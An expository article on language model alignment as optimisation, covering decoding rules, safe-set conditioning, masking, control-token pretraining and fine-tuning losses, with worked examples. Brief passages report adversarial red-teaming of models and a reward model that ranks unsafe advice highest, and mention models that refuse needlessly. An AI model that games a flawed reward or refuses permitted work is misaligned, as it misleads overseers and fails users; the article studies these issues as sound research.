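# Language model alignment as an optimisation problem, and how practical decoding departs from it

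## What does a language model compute, and when is an output chosen?

Language model alignment is the effort to make a language model produce the text people want and, above all, to keep it from producing harmful text. Researchers often write this as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is either to return the best safe response or to train the model to earn the highest average score from human judges while staying close to the original model. These problems have exact solutions in theory, but working systems only approximate them. Developers train a model to compute probabilities, and a separate procedure uses these to build a response piece by piece, sometimes under settings that the training did not assume. The quality and safety of the text depend on both steps.

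### Tokens and the probability of a response

A language model is a system that predicts how a text continues. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a toy model with a four-word vocabulary takes the words "So long and thanks for" and computes a probability for each possible next word: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. Text in other languages is split more finely. For example, a German title quoted by Jurafsky and Martin has 12 words and 27 tokens. The network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and this score can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all.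 In the toy model, the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5. Dividing 3.32 by 7.5 gives the probability of 0.44 for "all". Because an exponential is never zero, every token keeps some probability.

To generate more than one token, the system appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. After "all" is appended, the next probabilities in the textbook's example are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". Models that work this way, from left to right and conditioned on their own earlier output, are called autoregressive. They are the most common language models in use.

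The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. Write x for the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, and y for the response, the whole sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₖ that comes back. Then

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₖ|x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. In the toy example the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The last token of a complete response is a special end-of-sequence token, so the length of a response is itself part of what the model predicts. For "all the" to be the entire response, the product needs one more factor, the probability that the end token comes next.

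This product is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) uses it to extend the distribution over the next symbol to a distribution over whole strings. Anyone with access to the network's probabilities can compute π(y|x) for a given response, but there are too many possible responses to list all their probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens.

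The letter π stands for "policy", a term that alignment research borrows from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for acting in a given situation. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a policy, in this case a probability distribution over responses given a context. This notation doesn't show individual tokens, though the system still produces them one by one.

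### The distribution and the decoding rule

The product of the model's next-token probabilities gives the probability of each possible response, but it does not determine which response a user will see. A decoding rule is the procedure that turns the next-token probabilities into an actual output. Plain sampling draws each token at random according to the model's unaltered probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step.

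Suppose a hundred people send the toy model the phrase above. Under plain sampling, about 44 see "all" as the next word, 33 see "the", 15 see "your" and 8 see "that". Under greedy decoding, with the same network and parameters, all hundred see "all".

The argmax of a score is the option with the highest score. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives three tokens a, b and c the scores 3, 2 and 0, so the argmax is a and the maximum is 3. Greedy decoding takes the argmax at every step. The mode of a distribution is the argmax of its probability. For a language model, the mode is the single most probable complete response.

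Greedy decoding need not find the mode. Take a model whose response begins with "Yes" at probability 0.6 or with "No" at 0.4. After "Yes" two endings are equally likely, so each of those complete responses has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. After "No" one ending has probability 0.9, and the response that contains it comes to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding commits itself to "Yes" and ends with a response of probability 0.30, while the mode begins with "No". Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, accordingly class greedy decoding as an approximate method for finding the most probable sequence. (Most deployed systems do not look for that sequence at all, partly because the most probable text is often poor text.)

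Plain sampling draws each token from its conditional probability, which is exactly equivalent to drawing the whole response from π(y|x). Over many draws, the frequency of each response therefore approaches its probability. A rule that alters the token probabilities before drawing, even slightly, generally loses this property.

Writers often conflate a model's distribution with the rule for choosing an output from it, partly because they use the word "decoding" in different senses. Jurafsky and Martin use it for choosing a token from the model's probabilities, by whatever rule. Welleck and colleagues define it as maximising a score and treat sampling separately. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first defines decoding broadly, as any procedure that turns a finished model's distributions into output sequences, but a few pages later equates the decoding problem with selecting the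 most probable sequence. Plain sampling fits only the broad definition, since it does not look for the most probable sequence. Even Jurafsky and Martin, after describing generation by sampling, explain prompting a few pages later as having the model respond with the most likely word.

This looseness does little harm in an introduction, but it matters more when someone proves or measures a property of the trained distribution and then attributes it to the text that users receive. To avoid this confusion, Welleck and colleagues write p for the model's distribution and g for the distribution of outputs from the whole generating procedure, given the model and settings such as the temperature (a number that makes sampling more or less random). The two distributions are the same under plain sampling, while greedy decoding gives a g that puts probability 1 on one response. For most other procedures,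 nobody can calculate g directly, and researchers can learn about it only by running the procedure and collecting its outputs.

Takakura and colleagues treat the step after training as a transformation that turns the trained policy π into a different policy, from which the user's response comes. One of their examples is best-of-n, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. They remark that people rarely use an aligned model as it is. If so, the responses users see usually come from a different distribution than the one training produced.

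Ji and colleagues divide each decoding step into two parts. The decoder first chooses a distribution over next tokens, then samples from it or takes its mode. In greedy decoding, that distribution puts all its probability on one token. They argue that the familiar decoding rules are exact solutions of optimisation problems rather than rules of thumb. Each problem balances the average score of the next token against a penalty on the shape of the distribution. Because their derivation covers one token at a time, a rule can be optimal in this sense at every step and still miss the best whole response, as greedy decoding does in the "Yes" and "No" example.

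### Averages, spread and distance

The objectives of alignment are mostly about averages over responses, and about how far one distribution lies from another. The expected value of a quantity is its average over many draws, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

E[f] = Σ π(y|x) f(y), summed over all responses y

If a model returns a 10-token response with probability 0.7 and a 50-token response with probability 0.3, the expected length is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 tokens, though neither response has that length. Similarly, an expected value can be good even when some individual outputs are very bad.

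Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p log p

where log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when one option has probability 1, and largest when all options are equally likely. The toy model's four next-word probabilities have an entropy of 1.21, not far below the maximum for four options, log 4 = 1.39. Greedy decoding from the same model produces an output distribution with entropy 0.

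The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a distribution p lies from a distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a model answers a question "Yes" or "No" with probability 0.5 each, and training moves these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, which is 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. The divergence of the old distribution from the new one is 0.51, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Alignment objectives usually put the model in training first and the older model second, as Takakura and colleagues do. The divergence in that order is infinite if the new model gives any probability to a response that was impossible under the old one.

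### How training sets the probabilities

Training usually follows a fixed order. In pretraining, developers adjust the network on a very large body of text to raise the log-probability of each next token, an objective that *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes as a sum over all positions in the text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not follow instructions, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out. Supervised fine-tuning repeats the next-token training on a smaller collection of instructions paired with suitable responses. For reward learning, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a number r(x,y). In reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards those that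 score well. A penalty on the KL divergence commonly keeps the policy near a reference model, πref, which is usually the fine-tuned model from which this stage began. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains directly on the comparisons. For tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, a checking program can supply the reward. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Trinity Large preferred checkable rewards where they had them and used a learned reward model elsewhere. All these stages change the model's probabilities without fixing the decoding rule that will be used after training, although reinforcement learning needs some decoding rule to generate the responses it trains on.

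### Four responses to one prompt

We can work out the formulas by hand for a small invented example. Someone asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the reference model can return only four responses.

| Response | Content | Reference probability | Reward | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Advises calling a plumber | 0.40 | 0 | Yes |
| B | Suggests a plunger | 0.30 | 1 | Yes |
| C | Explains step by step how to use a plunger and clean the trap | 0.20 | 2 | Yes |
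| D | Gives the longest instructions, which include mixing two drain cleaners that together release toxic gas | 0.10 | 3 | No |

The rewards represent the output of a reward model trained on the judgements of people who liked detailed help. The ranking is sensible for A, B and C but wrong for D, which earns the highest reward for its extra detail and loses none for the toxic gas. This error is deliberate. If the reward were right about every response, a method that optimised it more strongly could only give better answers, and the example could not show the difference between a high score and a good response.

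The mode of the reference model is A, with probability 0.40 and reward 0. Under plain sampling the expected reward is

0.40 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.0

D contributes 0.3 of that total, exactly as much as B, although it turns up only a third as often.

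## What would it mean to give the best safe answer?

In the drain example, the simplest way to deal with response D is to rule it out. Let S(x) be the safe set, meaning the responses to prompt x that count as acceptable. Here it contains A, B and C. The "best" of these could be the most probable or the most highly rewarded. The system could also sample from S(x) instead of picking a best response.

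### Three goals for one model

The most probable safe response is

argmax π(y|x) over y in S(x)

which is A in the example. If reward replaces probability, the formula becomes

argmax r(x,y) over y in S(x)

and the answer is C. Conditional generation draws a response from the model's own distribution, given that the response is safe:

π(y|x, safe) = π(y|x) / π(S(x)|x) for y in S(x), and 0 for every other response

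where π(S(x)|x) is the total probability of all safe responses. In the example this total is 0.9, so A gets 0.40/0.9 = 0.444, B gets 0.333 and C gets 0.222.

| Goal | Output in the example | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable safe response | Always A | 0 |
| Highest-reward safe response | Always C | 2 |
| Sample conditioned on safety | A 44.4%, B 33.3%, C 22.2% | 0.78 |

Conditioning lowers the average reward, which was 1.0 for the reference model, because D had the highest reward of all. It also leaves the proportions among the safe responses alone, so A is still twice as likely as C. For any distribution q that puts all its probability on safe responses,

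KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π conditioned on safety) − log π(S(x)|x)

and the first term on the right is zero only when q is the conditional distribution itself. Conditioning is therefore the smallest change, in KL divergence, that removes every unsafe response. In the example the divergence from the reference model is 0.105, against 0.92 for always returning A and 1.61 for always returning C. (Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty makes a similar trade, and its solution resembles conditioning too.) The price of such a small change is that conditioning does nothing to improve the safe answers.

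### What the argmax takes for granted

Both argmax formulas assume that somebody has defined S(x) for every prompt. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a system as safe if none of its outputs falls in a set of prohibited outputs. For a medical assistant in a hospital, that set includes instructions for self-harm, discriminatory statements about patients and treatment suggestions that contradict approved clinical guidelines. The paper notes that the details may vary between systems. Even within one system, harm comes in degrees. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web text from 0 to 5 and treated scores of 4 and 5 as significantly harmful. Moving the cut-off by one point changes the safe set and may change the best response in it.

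Some researchers avoid the yes-or-no boundary. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) use a numerical safety score whose average must reach a threshold. A model can meet this condition even if some of its responses are unsafe. They also point out that a model which refuses to answer is technically harmless but quite unhelpful. If refusals count as safe, S(x) is almost never empty, but then only the score being maximised can separate a useful answer from a refusal.

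An argmax returns whatever ranks highest, so the score must be right about the top-ranked response. The reward in the drain example is wrong about D, but this does no harm as long as S(x) excludes D. If the safety classifier fails to detect the toxic gas and marks D as safe, the highest-reward "safe" response is D every time. Sampling conditioned on the same faulty classifier returns D in 10% of cases, which is bad, but no worse than the reference model. Probability is also an unreliable score, because it ranks A first merely for being common.

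An exact rule can still be a poor score to maximise. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) had a computer complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, and used a rule-based checker to test each new line for metre, rhyme and a proper sentence ending. The computer's lines passed 44% of the time and Shakespeare's own passed 45%, which Yang and Klein attribute largely to the narrowness of the checker. Maximising this score over acceptable lines would rule out more than half of the originals.

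Even with a perfect safe set and a perfect score, the system still has to find the highest-scoring safe response among too many responses to list. Greedy decoding can miss it, and best-of-n with the unsafe responses removed returns a candidate without proving that it is the best. Conditional generation is easier. The system can use rejection sampling, which draws complete responses from the model until one is safe and returns it. This samples from exactly the conditional distribution and takes 1/π(S(x)|x) draws on average. That average is 1.11 draws in the drain example, but it would be ten million if only one response in ten million were safe.

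Finally, choosing the argmax makes sense only if people want a single answer. That seems right for the drain, where returning C every time is better than a lottery that mostly returns A or B. It is wrong for some other tasks. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions generating random numbers and test cases for a program, where people draw many outputs to approximate a distribution. An argmax would return the same test case each time.

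### The exact next-token rule

Rejection sampling throws away whole responses. To avoid this, a system would have to build a safe response token by token, and there is an exact rule for doing so.

Let s(y₁…yₜ) be the chance that the finished response will be safe, given its first t tokens, if plain sampling supplies the rest. The probability that the next token is yₜ and that the response ends up safe is the ordinary probability of yₜ times s(y₁…yₜ). Dividing by the chance of a safe ending before that token gives the conditional probability:

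π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁, safe) = π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) × s(y₁…yₜ) / s(y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all possible next tokens, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The numerator is a token's ordinary probability times the chance that the response will finish safely after that token.

Multiplying these factors over a whole response shows that the rule is exact. The s in each numerator cancels the s in the next denominator, so the product is π(y|x)/π(S(x)|x) if the complete response is safe and 0 if it is not. Here π(S(x)|x) is the chance, before the first token, that the response will be safe. This is the conditional distribution defined earlier.

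Suppose two possible first tokens each have probability 0.5, and a response is safe with probability 0.1 after one and 0.9 after the other. The probabilities of choosing each token and then giving a safe response are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives the tokens' probabilities conditioned on safety, 0.1 and 0.9. Conditioning on safety thus makes the model less likely to choose the risky token, before anything unsafe has appeared.

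Several groups have written down the same rule for different purposes. Yang and Klein derive it for any property a finished text might have, such as formality. Park and colleagues use it for text that must follow a formal grammar, and call s the expected future grammaticality. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) call s future validity and identify the rule as a Doob transform, a construction from probability theory that conditions a random process on its future.

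### Why masking gives a different distribution

Masking is a more common way to enforce a constraint. At each step the decoder sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a version in which a parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens that the grammar allows next. Any decoding rule can then choose among them. Nie and colleagues describe masking as standard in production systems that must return code or structured data.

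Masking amounts to replacing s with 1 in the exact rule wherever s is above zero. In the example with two equally likely first tokens, both have some safe continuation, so the mask blocks neither and each keeps its probability of 0.5. The mask blocks unsafe tokens later, so every finished response is safe, but half of the responses begin with the risky opening, compared with a tenth under conditioning.

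The same thing happens in the drain example if C and D open with the same words, while A and B open differently. A mask can't block D until its wording differs from C's, and then all of D's probability passes to C, which gives A 0.40, B 0.30 and C 0.30. Conditioning spreads D's probability over all three in proportion to their own, which gives 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222. Masking gives a higher expected reward here only because the response that shares D's opening happens to be the best one.

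Park and colleagues give a contrasting case, in which masking made the model follow its instruction less often. They prompted Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model, for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. The model gave 0 and 1 about equal probability as the first digit, and the mask allowed both. After a 0, however, the grammar accepts only 00000, which breaks the instruction and to which the model gave an extremely low probability. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1.

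Nie and colleagues measured the gap as a total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are equal and 1 when they don't overlap. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the distance was 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets and ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings. They prove that masking matches the exact rule at a given step only when all the allowed tokens have the same chance of a valid ending.

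These figures are large partly because the constraints are severe. Without a mask, Qwen3-8B had about a one in ten million chance of producing a valid bracket string. Masking and conditioning each give every acceptable response at least its original probability, so the distance between them can't exceed the model's original chance of an unacceptable response. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 1% of the time, the two methods differ by at most 0.01. The choice between them probably matters little for most everyday prompts, but it matters much more for prompts that the model would usually answer unsafely, such as those designed by an attacker.

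Masking is still popular because it takes less computation. Nie and colleagues prove that computing the exact chance of a valid ending is #P-hard for general context-free grammars (at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult search problem), even with a very simple language model. Masking, by contrast, has become fast. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports a masking method for programming languages and JSON that runs at close to the speed of unconstrained decoding.

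Some methods lie in between. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts out as plain masking. After each response, it records how much probability the mask removed along the way and uses this to lower its estimates of s for the next attempt. The estimates converge to the true values, but slowly, and on some problems 2,000 samples hardly narrowed the gap. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) treats masking and ASAp as versions of one procedure that differ in how far they go back after an error. Masking returns to the token just before the error, and ASAp returns to the start of the response. The paper's own method usually goes back part of the way, giving up some accuracy for speed. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises a complete response. According to *TreeCoder* (2025), this approach, ASAp and a method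 that maintains many partial responses in parallel all converge to the true conditional distribution, but they need different amounts of time and memory.

A more faithful distribution does not necessarily give better answers. Park and colleagues ran ASAp and masking on program-writing problems with Mistral-7B, drawing 2,000 samples per method on each problem. On one problem, ASAp found the correct program 1,588 times and masking found it 12 times. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, ASAp found it 69 times and masking 363 times. Overall, the two methods solved nearly the same set of problems. Conditioning keeps the relative probabilities the model assigns to acceptable outputs, so it helps only to the extent that the model gives better outputs higher probability.

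### Predicting a safe ending

A parser can determine from the opening of a text whether any grammatical ending remains, but no such procedure exists for harm. Almost any opening has some harmless continuation, if only because the response can turn into a refusal. A perfect mask would therefore block almost nothing until the response is almost over, so a system that aims at safety needs to estimate how likely a safe ending is.

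Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, learns this estimate. They take finished texts that either have or lack the desired property, cut each one off at every possible point, and train a classifier to predict from the fragment whether the whole text has the property. During generation they multiply the classifier's output by the language model's next-token probabilities and rescale, as the exact rule requires. For the couplets, they trained the classifier on ten million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium, the model they wanted to steer. Because s describes how this particular model would continue, a classifier trained only on text from other sources would estimate a somewhat different quantity.

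One of the couplets shows how the classifier takes later syllables into account. The line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed too early, so the system wrote "pretty clear". FUDGE passed 44% of the time, compared with zero for the unmodified model and 21% for a version fine-tuned for the task. But the text became less fluent, and perplexity, a measure of how badly another language model predicts the text, rose from 44 to 71.

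Yang and Klein say that FUDGE can't guarantee that its output will have the desired property. The classifier makes mistakes, and to save time the method considers only the 200 most probable tokens at each step. In the couplet experiment they also sampled from only the ten highest-ranked tokens, so the output came from an altered version of an estimated conditional distribution. A failed rhyme is harmless, but if the property were safety, FUDGE could still produce a dangerous opening if the classifier gave it even a small chance of ending well.

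### Training on labelled text

Control-token training builds the condition into the model. A control token is a marker that records some property of the text after it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored each sentence of the training text with an automatic classifier, then put a "good" marker before sentences that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. For computer code, they marked each line. They trained the model on all the marked text, so it learned what text tends to follow each marker. To generate text, they started from the "good" marker. In the ideal case, the model's next-token probabilities then already account for the chance of a good ending, so generation needs no separate classifier.

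The experiments used models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of the generated text, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 after ordinary training to 0.0011 after training with control tokens. Removing the low-scoring documents before training was a strong alternative, but it reduced general ability more on two of the three tasks. Control tokens made the text somewhat less varied. Starting early also helped. For leaks of personal information, using control tokens throughout training gave a score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the best method that used feedback only in the second half of training.

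Korbak and colleagues found the limits of training with markers when they had another language model write prompts to provoke bad output. The models trained with markers did better than ordinary ones, by up to a factor of ten on toxicity and personal information. But their scores kept getting worse through all ten rounds of attack, with no sign of levelling off. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so under plain sampling a "good" marker can make a bad response rare but never impossible.

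The sampling also departed from the formula. Korbak and colleagues measured toxicity with settings that favour probable tokens, so the score of 0.0011 reflects both the model and those settings. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that in the toxicity and personal-information tests, the decoder set the probability of both markers to zero. Each generated text therefore carried an explicit "good" label only at the beginning, although the training labels applied to single sentences.

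Maini and colleagues later tried a related idea on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful training text, so the probability that the tag comes next roughly indicates how likely the current passage is to be harmful. Their decoder, SafeBeam, keeps several partial responses at once and drops those that the tag is likely to follow. Combined with filtered data, rewritten web pages and examples of refusal, this cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, but it also caused some unnecessary refusals. These figures measure the combined effect of all the methods, so they don't show how much the tag contributed. SafeBeam is also a deterministic search, so it wouldn't sample from the conditional distribution even if the tag were a perfect signal.

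In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the same group (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) then found that the safest time to introduce these measures depended on the decoding method. They trained models on 600 billion tokens and started the measures at the beginning, after 20% or after 60% of the training. Under top-k sampling, which draws from a fixed number of the most probable tokens, the models before and after instruction tuning were safest when the measures started after 20% or 60%. Under SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was safest.

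## What does supervised fine-tuning optimise?

Supervised fine-tuning uses only demonstrations (prompts paired with suitable responses), without a safe set or a reward. People write some of the demonstrations, and other models generate the rest.

### The loss and one training step

For a prompt x with the demonstrated response y, the loss is

L = −log π(y|x) = −Σ log π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the response

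and training lowers its average over the dataset. This is the cross-entropy loss of pretraining with the prompt left out of the sum. The model still reads the prompt and conditions on it, but it pays no penalty for failing to predict the user's question. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, explain, fine-tuning doesn't usually model the distribution of prompts at all.

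They also work through a single step. Suppose the model gives four possible next tokens the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstration contains the third. The loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. The gradient raises the third token's logit by 0.8 and lowers the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, in each case multiplied by a learning rate. In general the demonstrated token gains one minus its own probability, and every other token loses its own probability. With a learning rate of 1, the new probabilities are 0.26, 0.22, 0.43 and 0.09, and the loss falls to 0.84. (Real training changes the network's parameters rather than the logits themselves, so a step also shifts the predictions for other texts.)

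If every demonstration used the same token in a given context, that token's probability would climb towards 1. When demonstrators choose different tokens, their examples push the logits in different directions. The average push on a token's logit is the share of demonstrators who use that token minus the model's probability for it, so the pushes cancel when the two are equal.

### Copying the demonstrators' frequencies

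The same holds for whole responses. Write p(y|x) for the demonstrators' distribution. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, derives the relation

average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖π)

where H(p) is the entropy of the demonstrators' responses, which training can't change. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the model, and the ideal solution is π = p. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a divergence in the opposite order, with the model first. With the data first, the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for any demonstrated response approaches zero, so the model has to cover everything the demonstrators do.

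Suppose that half of the demonstrators answer the drain question with A (call a plumber), 30% with B (use a plunger) and 20% with C (the detailed safe instructions). The lowest possible average loss is the entropy of this distribution, 1.03. A model that gives each answer a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each has a loss of 1.55, and one that always returns A has an infinite loss. C is the most useful answer, but the loss depends only on how often each answer appears and the probability the model gives it.

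Now suppose 5% of the demonstrations are D, the answer that produces toxic gas, and the others keep their proportions relative to each other. A model that has reached the ideal solution then behaves as follows.

| Response | Share of demonstrations | Returned by plain sampling | Returned by argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
| B | 28.5% | 28.5% | 0 |
| C | 19% | 19% | 0 |
| D (unsafe) | 5% | 5% | 0 |

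With sampling, one user in twenty receives the dangerous advice, D. Always choosing the most probable response (the argmax) prevents this, but if 40% of demonstrators had given D and 20% had given each of the other three responses, every user would receive D.

Even 5% can be enough to make D the most probable response, because the argmax compares exact wordings rather than kinds of advice. If the safe demonstrators phrased each of their answers in ten equally common ways, and D always came in the same words, each wording of A would have a probability of 4.75%, compared with 5% for D.

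Plain sampling is the decoding rule that matches this objective. It returns each response as often as the demonstrators gave it, so the average score under any reward equals the demonstrators' average. To do better than the average demonstration, a developer has to change the data, the loss or the decoding rule.

### Filtering as conditioning

Changing the data is the simplest of these. Deleting every demonstration of D returns the training target to 50, 30 and 20%. This filtering is conditional generation again, applied to the demonstrators' distribution instead of the model's.

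*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) generalises this by weighting each response with a positive reward in proportion to that reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is ordinary filtering. With the drain example's faulty rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the target becomes 35% B, 47% C and 18% D, so weighting by reward more than triples the share of the dangerous answer.

When a model generates its own training data, filtering that data makes the target of fine-tuning the model's own distribution, conditioned on passing the filter. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, sampled four answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, for each of 100,000 maths questions and kept the roughly 140,000 answers that a checker accepted. Fine-tuning on these raised the model's average score on five maths benchmarks from 15.9 to 24.0, while fine-tuning on 100,000 worked solutions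 from an existing dataset raised it only to 18.0. If all four attempts at a question fail, that question drops out of the data, so the method can't teach the model to solve it.

Deleting D from the data doesn't set its probability to zero in the model. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model and lowers D's probability only indirectly, by raising the probabilities of the answers that remain. On prompts unlike the demonstrations, it may hardly lower D's probability at all.

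### Human prefixes and the model's own

During training, the model predicts each token from a prefix taken from a demonstration, but during generation it continues a prefix it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes it as the basic weakness of behaviour cloning, which trains a system to copy an expert's choices in situations the expert encountered. After making a mistake, the system may face situations the expert never did.

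In the worst case, one mistake leads to mistakes at every later step. With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, a 200-token response has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. The average number of errors per response would be 0.2 if errors didn't cause further errors, and about 19 in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a paper about continuous control, notes that in discrete settings the gap between training and execution error grows at most with the square of the length. Text is discrete, so its errors compound less severely than those of some physical systems.

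A low loss on human prefixes also limits how far the model's own responses can diverge from the demonstrators'. The KL divergence between the two distributions over responses is the sum of their per-token divergences, averaged over the demonstrators' prefixes. If the model's loss exceeds the minimum by 0.001 per token over 200 tokens, the total divergence is 0.2. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two distributions is then at most √(0.2/2), or about 0.32. This bound applies only when responses are sampled from the model's unmodified distribution. Other decoding rules can produce prefixes that were rare in the data, where a large error would have added little to the loss.

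Training a model on its own text reduces the mismatch. *Why do we need RLHF*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a study in which small models learned from a larger one. The small models followed instructions better when their training included text they had generated themselves than they did after supervised fine-tuning.

### Calibration and its price

A model that matches frequencies is also calibrated, meaning that its probabilities agree with how often things occur. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show why cross-entropy training tends towards calibration in pretraining. They take all the texts to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability, and compare the model's total probability for the group with the group's share of real text. Suppose the total is 0.7 and the share is 0.6. Multiplying the group's probabilities by 0.64 and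 renormalising everything would close the gap and lower the loss by 0.02. The loss is not at a minimum while such an adjustment is available, so a well-trained model that can represent these adjustments should have a small gap.

Training a model to match its training text leads to errors when the model can't distinguish true statements from false ones. If nothing in its training reveals a person's birthday, all 365 dates look alike, and a model that states birthdays as often as its training text does will usually get this one wrong. Answering "I don't know" would avoid the error but raise the loss, because the training text does give dates. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

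The paper's proof compares the model with the full distribution behind the training text, and its calibration measure covers only one threshold. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on much smaller datasets, and several passes over a small dataset can make a model overconfident on new prompts. OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which the paper reproduces, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

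### Changing the loss

Several recent methods train on demonstrations but weight them differently. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the expected reward, with a reward of 1 for responses that pass a filter and 0 for the rest. If the reference model generated the data and can produce everything the new policy can, then

E[r] under π = E[r × π/πref] under πref ≥ E[r × (1 + log(π/πref))] under πref

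because u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u. The only part of the right-hand side that depends on π is the average log-probability of the responses that pass, so fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the expected reward.

In the drain example, suppose B and C pass the filter. Before training, the expected reward and the bound are both 0.5. Fine-tuning on the filtered data ideally gives B a probability of 0.6 and C 0.4, which raises the expected reward to 1 and the bound to 0.85. A policy that always returned C would also have an expected reward of 1, but its bound would be minus infinity because it never returns B. Fine-tuning therefore strongly favours the first policy, which keeps the demonstrators' proportions, even though both have the same expected reward.

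As this example shows, the bound loosens when the model moves away from the reference. Qin and Springenberg's variant, iw-SFT, tightens it by giving more weight to demonstrations that the changing model has come to favour. Extreme weights make training noisy, so they limit them, to between 0.2 and 1.8 according to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025). They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning examples. Qin and Springenberg's results table compares it with a model from ordinary fine-tuning:

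| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | iw-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025, first paper | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH500 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 63.6 | 64.1 |

The ten-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to three problems out of 30, and two of the other three results barely differ, so this is weak evidence of a general improvement.

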